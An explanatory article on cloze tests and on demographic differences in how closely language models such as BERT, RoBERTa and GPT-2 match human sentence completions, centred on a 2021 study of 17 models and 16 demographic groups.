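# Demographic gaps in how well language models match people's sentence completions

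## How people and language models can be compared on the same missing word

In a cloze task, a person or a model supplies a word removed from a sentence. Teachers and psychologists have given people such tests since the 1950s, and language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn by a very similar exercise. Researchers can therefore give people and models the same sentences and count how often their answers match, both overall and within groups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity or native language. Studies published since 2021 have reported that some models match certain groups' answers more often than those of other groups. How much such a difference means depends a good deal on how the researchers calculated a single agreement score from the two sets of answers.

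### The cloze task

Wilson L. Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. A text counted as easy if most readers could restore the words he had deleted. McKamey (2006), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, traces the name to "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for people's ability to complete an unfinished shape. Taylor thought readers did something similar with sentences. Given "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", almost anyone supplies "ducks". The analogy may have been loose, since when McKamey tested 48 students of English as a second language, grammar and reading ability predicted their cloze scores but skill at completing visual patterns did not.

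Taylor counted a reader's answer as correct if it was the word the author had written. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes several later scoring rules that relaxed this requirement. Under one of them, "clozentropy", which Darnell developed around 1970, testers first gave the passage to a group of native speakers and then credited a learner's answer according to how common it had been in that group. Scoring a language model against the answers of women, or of people over 38, likewise replaces the author's word with a population's answers, but uses a narrower population.

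Psychologists who study prediction in reading collect people's answers and publish the tallies, known as completion norms, without treating any answer as the right one. For *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) recruited about 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gathered at least 100 answers for each sentence. Every sentence was missing its last word. The researchers told people to type the first word that came to mind, not the most interesting one.

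The share of people who give a particular completion is its cloze probability. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", "hive" has a cloze probability of 0.43, "swarm" 0.19 and "bee" 0.09, with a tail of rarer words. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something ___", "sour" has 0.94. Entropy condenses such a spread into one figure:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here x ranges over the different completions, and p(x) is the cloze probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when everyone gives the same word, and for n different words it is highest, at log₂ n, when all are equally common. In the sentence about the baby, "sour" contributes about 0.08 bits and six entries at 0.01 (five other words and a missing response) contribute about 0.07 each, for a total of 0.48. The sentence about bees has an entropy of 2.66. In the German *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, by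 Sterner, Stadler and Knolle, entropy runs from 0, for a sentence about a streetlamp that all 201 respondents finished with the word for "light", to 6.60 bits.

Cloze probability describes a word and entropy describes a sentence. Peelle and colleagues show why both are needed with two sentences that "refrigerator" is unlikely to complete: "At night the woman shut the front window and locked the ___" and "The woman enjoyed showing people her newly installed ___". In the first, a large majority of people give the same other word. In the second, "refrigerator" is one of many reasonable answers. This difference also matters when judging a model, because a model that misses "sour" disagrees with nearly every English speaker in the sample, while one that misses "hive" disagrees with fewer than half of them.

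### Why a model can take the same test

For a missing word, a language model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and sorting those probabilities gives a ranked list of words. Each person gives only one word, so researchers have to pool the answers of a group to get a ranked list they can compare with the model's. The comparison is therefore always between a model and a group of people, even when the question is how well the model suits an individual.

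The training method for Google's BERT model comes directly from Taylor. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15 percent of the word pieces in each training text at random, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and trained the model to recover the originals. BERT does this using the text on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2, described in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), uses only the text before it. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages by predicting each next word from all the words before it.

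When the last word is missing, this difference almost disappears because at most a full stop follows the gap. BERT loses half of the context it learned to rely on, while GPT-2 predicts from the preceding words as usual. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, used items with a gap near the front, such as "___ that deplete the ozone layer", where a model like GPT-2 would have no preceding words to predict from. All three models in their study had learned by filling masked gaps.

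One practical limit is the model's vocabulary. BERT's has 30,000 word pieces, and a rarer word may take two or more of them. BERT cannot produce a word split this way when the researcher asks for a single piece. People have no such restriction, and Peelle and colleagues collected 13,438 different words.

BERT and GPT-2 are base models, trained only to predict words in text. The cloze task is more or less what they were trained to do, so researchers can read off their answers without adding instructions or training them further. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the task for their English study of 17 models and 16 demographic groups, *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (2021), because further training for a practical application could introduce its own biases.

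Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and give answers that people rate well. Such a model has to be asked to complete a sentence, and the wording of the request affects the result. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, tested both kinds of model on the norms of Peelle and colleagues. They gave the largest GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the bare sentence. They told GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, to simulate how 100 people of different ages and backgrounds would finish it. They tried two wordings of this request and measured GPT-4o's entropy both from the probabilities of its 20 most likely next tokens and from the counts of 100 separate answers.

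GPT-4o came closest to the human figures overall, but its average entropy on the English sentences ranged from 1.54 bits below the human average to 1.06 bits above it, depending only on the prompt's wording and the method of counting. On individual sentences, its answers could be much more or much less varied than people's. People completed "The mother was against swearing, calling it a ___" with "sin" 86 percent of the time, while GPT-4o's most common answer made up only 23 percent of its responses. For "The elite country club was luxurious and ___", people's most common answer was "expensive", at 26 percent, while GPT-4o wrote "exclusive" 96 percent of the time. A chat model's cloze score therefore applies to that model under a particular prompt, and comparing it with a base model's score requires caution.

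### Sociolects, and a confusion about bias

A sociolect is the variety of a language typical of a social group, as a dialect is typical of a place. Some of its features are conspicuous, such as "dis" for "this". Others are mild preferences for one ordinary word over another, which nobody would notice in a single sentence. Cloze data can pick up these preferences because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which features to look for. However, they cannot tell from a difference in scores which words produced it.

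Most research on bias in language models concerns stereotypes, meaning what a model associates with a group. For example, a model that completes "The nurse said that ___ was tired" with "she" far more readily than with "he" has a stereotype about nurses and women. Zhang and colleagues instead measured whether a model's words match the words that members of a group choose themselves. A stereotype test mentions the group in the sentence, whereas in their test the group is the people filling the gap, so the sentence can be about an unrelated subject such as bees.

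How well a model matches a group's completions need not depend on whether it stereotypes that group. A model might reproduce crude stereotypes about old people and still match older people's completions better than anyone else's. Avoiding stereotypes can even reduce the match. If most members of a group would themselves write "she" in the sentence about the nurse, a model agrees with that group more by reproducing the stereotype. So a low match with young men is not evidence that a model portrays them negatively, and removing stereotypes from a model need not bring its vocabulary closer to theirs.

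### Scoring one sentence

Zhang and colleagues print the following example: "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___." Half of the people who finished it wrote "cry". Another 11 percent wrote "complain" and 8 percent "leave", and six rarer words complete the list of the nine most common: "squirm" and "pout" with 5 percent each, "fidget" and "yell" with 4 each, "pace" with 3 and "argue" with 2. The model's first choice is "run", with a probability of 0.12, and "bark" comes second with 0.08. "Pace" is third and "cry" fourth, at 0.07 each, and "laugh" and "growl" follow at 0.04. The model seems to have taken Cal for a dog, at least in part. "Cry" is the majority completion, the one that all annotators together gave most often. (An annotator here is simply a person whose completions researchers compare with a model's.)

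W is the human list and C is the model's list. The simplest score, precision at 1 (P@1), is 1 if the model's first word appears anywhere in W and 0 otherwise. Its average over many sentences is the share in which the model's first word was in W. P@k is 1 if any of the model's first k words is in W. For Cal, P@1 is 0 because "run" is not among the nine human words, but P@5 is 1 because "pace" and "cry" are. These scores depend on how many of the human answers W includes. The nine words cover 92 percent of the answers, and if even one annotator in the remaining 8 percent wrote "run", a complete list would change P@1 from 0 to 1.

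P@1 ignores near misses and gives "argue" the same credit as "cry". Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is meant to be finer. A matching word earns 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, and MRR is the average over sentences. The definition must also specify which word has to match and whose list the places are counted in. Researchers usually count places in the model's list, as Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard do in their definition. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print instead counts places in the human list, W, and uses the best place that any of the model's candidates holds there.

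| Score | What decides it for the Cal sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P@1 | "run" is not in the human list | 0 |
| P@5 | "pace" and "cry" are in the human list | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank of the majority completion in the model's list | "cry" is fourth | 1/4 |
| Reciprocal rank of any listed completion in the model's list | "pace" is third | 1/3 |
| Formula printed by Zhang and colleagues | "cry", one of the model's candidates, is first in the human list | 1 |

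The printed formula gives full marks to a model that took Cal for a dog, which is odd enough to raise doubts about whether the published results were calculated that way. One clue is that MRR is lower than P@1 for all 17 models. The larger version of RoBERTa, the best performer, averages 61.9 percent on P@1 and 38.0 percent on MRR.

This pattern could not arise if the reciprocal rank counted any listed completion found in the model's list. That reciprocal rank would be 1 whenever P@1 is 1 and at least 0 whenever P@1 is 0, so its average could not fall below P@1.

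The printed formula could in principle produce an average below P@1, because it scores a sentence lower than P@1 does when the model's first word ranks low in the human list and none of its other candidates ranks at the top. But it also gives full credit whenever the group's favorite word is among the model's ten most likely words. An average of 38 percent would then mean that the favorite was missing from the top ten of the best model in the study in at least 62 percent of sentences. That is hard to believe, given that more than half of all annotators chose the same word in 40 percent of the sentences.

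Looking up the group's most common completion in the model's list fits the published averages much better. This score is 1 only if the model and the group have the same first choice, while P@1 accepts any word on the group's list, so the score should be well below P@1 if that list has more than one word. Zhang and colleagues most likely calculated the usual reciprocal rank but printed the formula the wrong way round. This is an inference from the averages, and checking their code could prove it wrong.

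### From scores to a group gap

To compare groups, researchers replace the list from all annotators with the list from one group, average the score over the sentences, and repeat this for every group. The group gap is the score of the best-matched group minus the score of the worst-matched group. Zhang and colleagues tie it to a criterion from the literature on fair machine learning. A model is ε-fair if its scores for any two groups differ by at most ε:

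|S(g) − S(h)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups g and h

The group gap is the smallest ε for which this holds. Suppose a model scores 60 percent for one group, 62 for two others and 64 for a fourth. The gap is 4 points, so the model is ε-fair for an ε of 4 points but not 3. Each measure has its own gap, and a model can have a smaller gap on P@1 than on MRR. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard instead report the standard deviation across groups, which is 1.4 points for the same four scores, so their figures are not directly comparable with the English ones.

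Zhang and colleagues note that the criterion is sometimes called min-max Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. The gap, however, doesn't measure how well the worst-off group fares. A model that scored 5 percent for every group would have a gap of zero and count as perfectly fair, ahead of the model with scores between 60 and 64, even though the second model's output matches every group's words far more often.

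## How much human groups differ in their completions

Apart from chance differences in who takes the test, a model can agree with one group more than another only if the groups' answers differ. Psychologists have long compared groups' answers directly, mainly to learn whether sentences they had tried out on young adults would also suit older people. Their results indicate how large a gap to expect between groups and what it could consist of.

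### Different favorites and wider spread

Two groups may prefer different words. Whitley, Naylor and Hadley (2024), in *Used to Be a Dime, Now It's a Dollar*, asked British and American adults to finish "How much can I buy for a ___". Among people aged 60 to 80, 83 percent of the British wrote "pound" and 87 percent of the Americans wrote "dollar". Each group agreed among themselves about equally, with entropies of 0.88 bits for the British and 0.77 for the Americans, and nobody in either group gave the other's favorite.

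Groups can also share a favorite completion but differ in how many people choose it. Hamberger, Friedman and Rosen (1996), in *Completion norms collected from younger and older adults for 198 sentence contexts*, included the sentence "The bar window had a neon ___". "Sign" was the most common answer in both age groups, but 97 percent of the older adults gave it and only 52 percent of the younger ones. Most of the other younger adults wrote "light". The entropy of the answers was 0.21 bits for the older group and 1.14 bits for the younger. A model that answers "sign" therefore matches a larger share of the older adults than of the younger ones.

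### Age and education

Hamberger and colleagues wrote their sentences for research on Alzheimer's disease and wanted nearly everyone to finish each one with the same noun. They tested 100 younger adults, aged 18 to 56, and 30 older adults, aged 65 to 82. Each person's score was the number of sentences, out of 198, that they finished with the most common word. The younger adults averaged 178.1 and the older adults 181, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all 130 people, scores rose slightly with age, with a correlation of 0.18. In the published list, the most common word was the same for both age groups in every sentence. But the older adults were not always more unanimous. For "The lost dog was returned to his ___", 90 percent of the younger adults wrote "owner", compared with 73 percent of the older adults, many of whom wrote "master".

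Education made more difference than age. Younger adults with more than 16 years of education averaged 181.6, and the rest averaged 175.6. Socioeconomic status produced almost the same difference. Hamberger and colleagues considered all these relationships weak and estimated that they explained no more than 6 percent of the variance in scores. This fits the strongest correlation they found over all 130 people, which was 0.24 for socioeconomic status (0.24² is about 0.06). The equivalent for age is 3 percent. For education among the younger adults alone, 6 percent is a little low. The t-test that compares the two averages can be converted into a share of variance:

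r² = t² / (t² + df)

Here t is 3.14 and df, the number of people minus two, is 98, which gives 9 percent. Still, someone who always gave the most common word would agree with an average member of the more educated group on 92 percent of the 198 sentences and with an average member of the less educated group on 89 percent, a difference of only six sentences.

These sentences leave little room for disagreement, however. In 28 of them, all 100 younger adults gave the same word. For *Sentence–Final Word Completion Norms for Young, Middle-Aged, and Older Adults*, Lahar, Tun and Wingfield (2004) collected answers from 358 adults in four age groups, using 119 sentences from a set that Bloom and Fischler published in 1980. Some of these sentences had fairly open endings, but the answers were again highly consistent across age groups. They differed more from the 1980 answers than between age groups,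 mainly in the loosely constrained sentences. When the answers were collected may therefore matter as much as the age of the people who gave them.

Whitley and colleagues found a larger age difference. They took 200 supposedly predictable sentences from a hearing test and counted a sentence as predictable if at least 67 percent of a group finished it with the same word. Their study had 240 participants, 60 in each of four groups. Each person saw half of the sentences, so every sentence has 30 answers per group. (The abstract of the accepted manuscript gives the total as 120, which is the number of people who completed each sentence.)

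| Group | Predictable sentences, of 200 | Average share of the most common word | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, 60 to 80 | 109 | 67.8% | 1.38 bits |
| British, 19 to 31 | 75 | 59.5% | 1.78 bits |
| American, 60 to 80 | 107 | 69.5% | 1.33 bits |
| American, 19 to 31 | 81 | 59.4% | 1.83 bits |

The counts of predictable sentences exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a sentence drops out of the count when agreement falls from 70 to 60 percent. On average, the share of people who gave the most common word was 8 to 10 percentage points higher among the older adults.

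Nearly all of this difference is in how widely each group's answers are spread. When Whitley and colleagues combined the two British age groups, the most common word had an average share of 62.3 percent, only 1.4 points below the average of the two groups' separate figures. For the Americans, the drop was 0.9 points. If young and old people had often preferred different words, combining them would have lowered the share much more. It would fall by half if each group had a different top word, with equal shares, and never used the other's.

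The age of the sentences may explain some of the difference in spread. The test's developers tried out the original sentences in the 1970s on young Americans averaging 16 or 17 years old, and kept a sentence even if only 2 of the 12 people in a group gave the intended word. Those teenagers would now be in their sixties, roughly the same generation as the older Americans Whitley and colleagues tested. Some of the sentences are dated, such as one about a television with a 12-inch screen. Young people might agree with one another more about recently written sentences, and Whitley and colleagues suggest that the effect may be due to birth cohort rather than aging.

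They also tested 200 sentences with open endings, such as "You want to think about the ___", and found no significant age difference in entropy. But 30 people typically gave about 25 different words for such a sentence, so a sample of this size could hardly have revealed a difference.

Differences between generations are larger in word-association tests, where people see a single word and write down the first word it brings to mind. With no sentence to narrow the choice, the most common answers can differ too. Hirsh and Tree (2001), in *Word association norms for two cohorts of British adults*, gave 90 words to 45 people in their twenties and 45 people aged 66 to 81. The two groups had the same most common answer for only 36 of the words. For "couch", the younger group's favorite was "potato" and the older group's was "settee". For "basket", the favorites were "ball" and "shopping". Even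 when the groups shared a favorite, it could be more popular in one of them. "Fork" was the top answer to "knife" in both, but 73 percent of the older people gave it, compared with 47 percent of the younger ones. Some of the 54 mismatches are probably near ties that a few more participants could have reversed, but in 13 cases nobody in one group gave the other group's favorite.

The older people in this study agreed with one another more than the younger people did, as older people did with the hearing-test sentences. Hirsh and Tree caution that all of their young participants were university graduates, while only one of the older ones was. If education makes answers more uniform, as it seemed to for Hamberger and colleagues, this imbalance should have reduced the age difference. But the evidence that answers become more uniform with age is mixed. According to Hirsh and Tree, an earlier study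 by Burke and Peters found no effect of age on variability, and a 1964 American study by Tresselt and Mayzner reported more variety among older people.

A more recent analysis also suggests that age effects are modest and depend on the word. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, used English word associations collected online between 2011 and 2018. He represented the meaning of each person's three answers to a word as a numerical vector, then tested whether people further apart in age gave answers further apart in meaning. They did for 10 of 25 social and economic terms, most clearly for "ethnicity", "education" and "society". The highest correlations were only about 0.20, and some of the other terms showed no relationship. Durstewitz offers the analysis as a proof of concept.

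People may also accept words they would not have produced first. Someone who writes "neon light", for example, may well find "neon sign" just as good. In *Adult age differences in judgments of semantic fit* (2004), 130 young and 173 older adults rated how well various plausible words fitted 123 sentences. The two groups' ratings largely agreed, and the exceptions appeared to reflect each generation's vocabulary and interests.

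### Country and gender

British and American adults differed in the opposite way from young and old. For the 200 supposedly predictable sentences, Whitley and colleagues found almost the same average share for the most common word in both countries (62.3 and 63.6 percent) and almost the same entropy, but the most common word differed in 37 sentences. Some of these differences may reflect near ties. For "Ruth poured herself a cup of ___", the British consistently wrote "tea", while the older Americans were almost evenly split between "tea" and "coffee", so a few people could decide which word came first. Only 48 sentences were predictable in all four groups, and in 45 of them all four groups shared the same most common word.

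The most direct comparison of country and gender differences comes from word associations. In *Demographic-Aware Word Associations*, Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea (2017) used Amazon Mechanical Turk to survey more than 800 people in India and the United States in English, and balanced the answers by gender. They chose about two thirds of their 286 words because men and women, or Indians and Americans, were known to use them differently. The other 99 came from a standard list first published in 1910 and better reflect ordinary differences. For each answer, Garimella and colleagues checked whether it was the most common one in the person's own group and in the other group.

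| People answering | Match with own group's favorite | Match with the other group's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 29% | 20% (Indians' favorite) |
| Indians | 23% | 18% (Americans' favorite) |
| Women | 25% | 24% (men's favorite) |
| Men | 23% | 22% (women's favorite) |

Americans gave the Indians' most common answer nine points less often than their own, while women gave the men's only one point less often than their own. Women gave the men's most common answer slightly more often than the men did, which is possible because women's answers were less varied, averaging 57 different answers per word against the men's 62. Indians and Americans differed in both their most common answers and how varied their answers were. For example, Indians most often answered "health" with "wealth", while Americans most often answered "good". Americans' answers were less varied overall.

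Garimella and colleagues then tried to predict people's country and gender from their answers. They assigned each answer to the group that gave it more often, then took a majority vote across each person's answers. This identified the country correctly for 94 percent of people, but the gender for only 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With the full list of words, gender accuracy was 56 percent.

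Another of their results suggests a much larger gender difference. When they counted any of a group's ten most common answers as a match, men matched the men's list 79 percent of the time and the women's list 63 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the guessing test, because each person answered about 50 words, and a consistent 16-point difference over that many answers should usually be enough to tell men from women. The guessing test is probably the better guide, because it uses all of a person's answers and doesn't depend on a cutoff of ten.

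There is no consistent evidence that men and women make different kinds of association either. Vylomova, Shcherbakov and colleagues (2017), in *Men Are from Mars, Women Are from Venus*, collected 4,997 questionnaires from Russians aged 16 to 26 and found no significant gender difference in the most frequent answers. The women were more likely to give a word that forms a common phrase with the prompt, and the men to give one related to it in meaning, such as a synonym or an opposite. Garimella and colleagues noticed the reverse in the United States, where men completed a phrase by answering "mountain" with "lion" and women gave an opposite by answering "heavy" with "light". The American observation rests on selected examples. The Russian one is a statistical result, though its sample consists mostly of students. The Russian answers also differed by field of study, even after adjusting for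 gender.

### Ethnicity and native language

Evidence on ethnicity is scarce and old. Belcher and Campbell (1968), in *An Exploratory Study of Word Associations of Negro College Students*, gave two lists of 50 words to Black American students, with 50 students per list. Their answers were generally similar to those in earlier norms. The students were slightly less likely to answer a word with its opposite, but some answers suggested that they had misread or misunderstood the word, so part of the difference may reflect reading rather than word preference. Garimella and colleagues asked participants about their ethnicity but compared answers only by country and gender.

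The sentence norms contain even less evidence about native language, because researchers usually recruit native speakers. Whitley and colleagues required English as a first language, and Hamberger and colleagues accepted only people who had learned it before age four. The comparison of India with the United States is the closest to a test of native language's effect, since many Indians learn English as a second language. Some of the large difference between the two countries could come from language rather than culture, but Garimella and colleagues could not separate the two because their survey had no question about native language.

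## The English study of 17 models and 16 groups

Researchers seldom break down published sentence norms by ethnicity or education, but Peelle and colleagues had asked their participants about both and put the raw data online. In a study presented in November 2021, Zhang and colleagues sorted these participants into 16 demographic groups and measured how often each of 17 base models matched each group's words. As far as they knew, nobody had asked before whose language such models reflect. Psychologists had given cloze tests to different age groups and to people with different native languages, but Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard knew of nobody who had used those answers to evaluate a language model.

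### The people behind the norms

Peelle and colleagues wanted sentences for experiments on speech perception. They chose 615 target words and tried to write at least four sentences for each, two that made the word easy to guess and two that did not. They ended up with 3,085 short sentences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), which tests language models against the same norms, reports that nearly all the sentences are between 7 and 10 words long. Many have fairly open endings, and an average sentence drew 35 different words from 104 people.

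The study divided the sentences into 62 lists, nearly all with 50 sentences. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States, who earned $0.75 per list and could complete as many lists as they wished. They completed an average of 21.4 lists, with a standard deviation of 20.4, so some people contributed far more answers than others. About a third of the participants answered any given sentence.

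Participants were told to type the first word that came to mind, which suits a study of word preferences because it discourages people from searching for a clever answer. But the norms therefore contain what people produce quickly when paid per list, which may differ from what they would write in a letter.

Peelle and colleagues then checked the answers by hand and replaced 3,334 of them, about 1 percent. They corrected typing errors, such as "deet" for "deer" in a sentence about antlers, and combined singular and plural forms or different tenses where that seemed appropriate. When in doubt, they went by how the words sounded. These replacements could have erased a few real differences between groups in spelling or grammar, but with so few answers changed, the effect on any group's score should be small. Zhang and colleagues also ignored multi-word answers.

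The demographic questions were optional, and participants sometimes answered them more than once if they completed several lists. In the few cases where a person's answers conflicted, Peelle and colleagues kept the more frequent one. Their article gives only the participants' sex and ages, which ranged from 21 to 72 and averaged 40. Zhang and colleagues took education and ethnicity directly from the data.

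### Four splits and sixteen groups

Zhang and colleagues divided the annotators in two on each of four attributes:

| Attribute | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 38: 147 people | 38 or over: 159 |
| Education | Under 16 years: 151 | 16 years or more: 153 |
| Gender | Female: 165 | Male: 138 |
| Ethnicity | White: 256 | Non-white: 47 |

The study had 307 annotators, and each row adds up to slightly fewer because a few people skipped the question. The researchers chose age and education cutoffs that made the halves roughly equal. An American bachelor's degree takes about 16 years of education, so the education split roughly separates graduates from everyone else. The age groups are much closer together than those in most of the psychologists' comparisons. "Older" begins at 38 here, while the older adults whom Hamberger, Whitley and their colleagues tested were all at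 least 60.

No cutoff could balance the ethnicity groups, because white annotators outnumber all others by more than five to one. The non-white category also combines people of every other background. If Black and Asian Americans, for example, differ from white Americans in opposite directions, the two differences would partly cancel out.

Crossing the four two-way splits gives 16 groups, such as white women under 38 with at least 16 years of education. The largest group has 51 members and the smallest has 2. The 16 groups contain 299 participants, excluding eight who left at least one attribute blank.

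The paper labels the groups with emojis for brevity. Zhang and colleagues asked two experts on emojis and cultural identity whether this would reinforce stereotypes, and both thought it would not. But the emojis disappear from plain-text copies of the paper, and only a few groups are also described in words.

However, the group sizes are enough to work out one attribute, whether a group is white or non-white. The eight smallest groups have 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 9, 10 and 11 members, which adds up to 47, the number of non-white annotators. Any other eight groups would add up to more than 47, so these must be the eight non-white groups. The eight white groups have between 19 and 51 members each.

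### How well the groups agreed with the whole sample

Before analyzing the models, Zhang and colleagues checked how the annotators differed. They calculated the share of each annotator's answers that matched the majority vote of all annotators, then averaged these shares within each group. The group averages range from 58.1 to 75.4 percent, a gap of about 17 points.

| | People | Lowest group average | Highest group average | Average over all people |
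|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight white groups | 252 | 64.4% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Eight non-white groups | 47 | 58.1% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

When each group is weighted by its size, as in the last column, white annotators agreed with the majority about 3 points more often than non-white annotators did. This is much smaller than the 17-point gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, which have only two and three members respectively. Among the white groups, the gap is only 4.2 points. Zhang and colleagues single out four groups as outliers, all non-white. One consists of young men with less education, and the other three have more education.

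People within a group differed from each other far more than the groups did. In the largest group, one person matched the majority in 52 percent of sentences and another in 82 percent. In a group of 20, scores ranged from 34.3 to 81.0 percent. Age, gender, education and ethnicity are therefore poor predictors of how conventional a person's completions will be.

These percentages are also surprisingly high if a match means giving the single most common word. Suppose an average sentence has 104 answers and 35 different words. The most common word could account for at most 70 answers, or 67 percent, and only if each of the other 34 words came from one person. In real sentences, more than one person gave several of the less common words, like "complain" and "leave" in the sentence about Cal, so the true average must be lower, yet the annotators averaged 66 percent. Zhang and colleagues probably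 counted an answer as a match if it was on a short list of the most common words, as their definition of P@1 allows. If so, the scores measure how often people gave one of the usual answers, and two groups with different favorites could score the same.

### The models' scores

The 17 models were freely available base models from 2018 to 2020. They had between 11 million and about 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT-3, the largest OpenAI model at the time, because it was not open source.

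Zhang and colleagues tested three families besides BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster model trained to imitate BERT. ALBERT saves memory by using the same parameters in several layers. ELECTRA trains two networks together: a generator that proposes words for the gaps and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from the original words. They tested only the generator, because the discriminator doesn't produce completions.

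For every sentence, they took the ten entries in the model's vocabulary with the highest probability of filling the gap and scored them against each group's own list of completions. This may miss many answers that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, since *On the scaling relationship* reports that only about half of all the answers in these norms are single tokens for the models it covers.

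The table gives the results in percent and the gaps in percentage points. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two group scores because of rounding. "Cased" models distinguish capital from lowercase letters.

| Model | Average P@1 | Best-matched group | Worst-matched group | P@1 gap | MRR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, cased | 47.7 | 50.5 | 45.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| BERT base, uncased | 49.3 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
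| BERT base, multilingual | 15.9 | 20.7 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| BERT large, cased | 54.4 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| BERT large, uncased | 54.6 | 57.6 | 51.5 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 45.5 | 39.6 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| ALBERT base | 33.5 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| ALBERT large | 45.6 | 49.7 | 43.8 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 52.8 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 57.3 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
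| RoBERTa large | 61.9 | 65.2 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| ELECTRA small | 33.9 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| ELECTRA large | 47.3 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 48.4 | 51.3 | 46.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 50.3 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 53.1 | 54.3 | 50.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

RoBERTa large has the highest average, and its score for its worst-matched group, 58.4 percent, is higher than any model outside the RoBERTa family scores for any group. That makes it a good choice even for that group, although its gap between groups is among the widest. Most differences between models are much larger than those between groups. Model averages range from 15.9 to 61.9 percent, while the median gap between groups is 5.7 points, or about one sentence in 18.

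GPT-2 XL has the smallest P@1 gap, at 3.6 points, and nearly the smallest MRR gap. The multilingual version of BERT has the smallest MRR gap but is also by far the worst at the task. Its MRR averages only 7.2 percent, which leaves little room for a large absolute gap. Relative to its scores, the gap is large, with an MRR of 9.0 percent for its best-matched group and 6.0 percent for its worst-matched group. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 XL are 31.5 and 28.3 percent. The ε-fairness criterion rates both models the fairest, which obscures this difference.

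The small ELECTRA generator has the largest gap on both measures, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that ELECTRA models are the most sensitive to demographic attributes. More specifically, ELECTRA models seem to stand out because they match one group unusually well, while their worst-matched group is about as far below average as in other models. The small generator's best-matched group is 7.8 points above the model's average, and its worst-matched group is only 2.3 points below. Given the reported standard deviation for the 16 groups, the best-matched group alone accounts for around three quarters of the variance between them. The same is true of the large generator.

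In about two thirds of the models, the best-matched group is further from the average than the worst-matched group. The group gap doesn't show this, because it can be the same whether a model matches one group unusually well or another unusually badly. GPT-2 XL is an exception, with its worst-matched group 2.5 points below the average and its best-matched group 1.2 points above.

### The best-matched and worst-matched groups

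To test whether the models matched the same groups best, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 16 groups for each model, from best matched to worst, and averaged each group's ranks over the 17 models. The averages run from 3.1 to 13.8. If each model's ranking had been independent and random, most averages would have fallen between about 6 and 11, so the models tend to match the same groups best. But every model was compared with the same human answers, so a quirk of this sample would show up in all the rankings.

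The models best match white men under 40 with shorter education, according to Anders Søgaard, one of the paper's four authors, in the University of Copenhagen press release *Artificial intelligence favours white men under 40* (2021). In the paper, this group is white men under 38 with less than 16 years of education. Their average rank is 3.1, narrowly ahead of the next two groups at 3.4 and 4.0. The difference between 3.1 and 3.4 amounts to about five places in total across the 17 models. The fourth group averages 6.1.

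The models matched young non-white men's sentence completions worst. These men make up two of the 16 groups, one with more education and one with less. Because both groups are non-white, they have between 5 and 21 members in total. Zhang and colleagues add that the models also matched older white speakers poorly, but don't state in words whether this applies to both men and women and to both levels of education.

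No single attribute explains this pattern. Neither being white nor being young is enough for a good match, since older white speakers rank low and young non-white men rank at the bottom. The effect of age seems to depend on ethnicity, or at least on something that varies with it in this sample.

Zhang and colleagues report scores only for the 16 groups, each of which combines age, gender, education and ethnicity. They give no overall scores by single attribute, such as one for all women and one for all men, and they do not estimate how much each attribute contributes with the others held constant. The study therefore cannot support a statement such as "language models match men better than women". It also does not show that less education improves the match, even though the best-matched group is less educated. Showing that would require comparing less and more educated annotators across all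 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

Ranks also make small differences look large. With a median gap of 5.7 points across 16 groups, neighboring groups are on average about 0.4 points apart, or about 12 of the 3,085 sentences. A change of one or two points could move a group several places.

An appendix to the paper compares the rankings of every pair of models using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The values lie between −0.2, for RoBERTa base and GPT-2 large, and 0.7, for ALBERT large and the smallest GPT-2. The average over all 136 pairs is about 0.33. Tau has a simple interpretation when there are no ties:

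share of group pairs in the same order = (1 + τ) / 2

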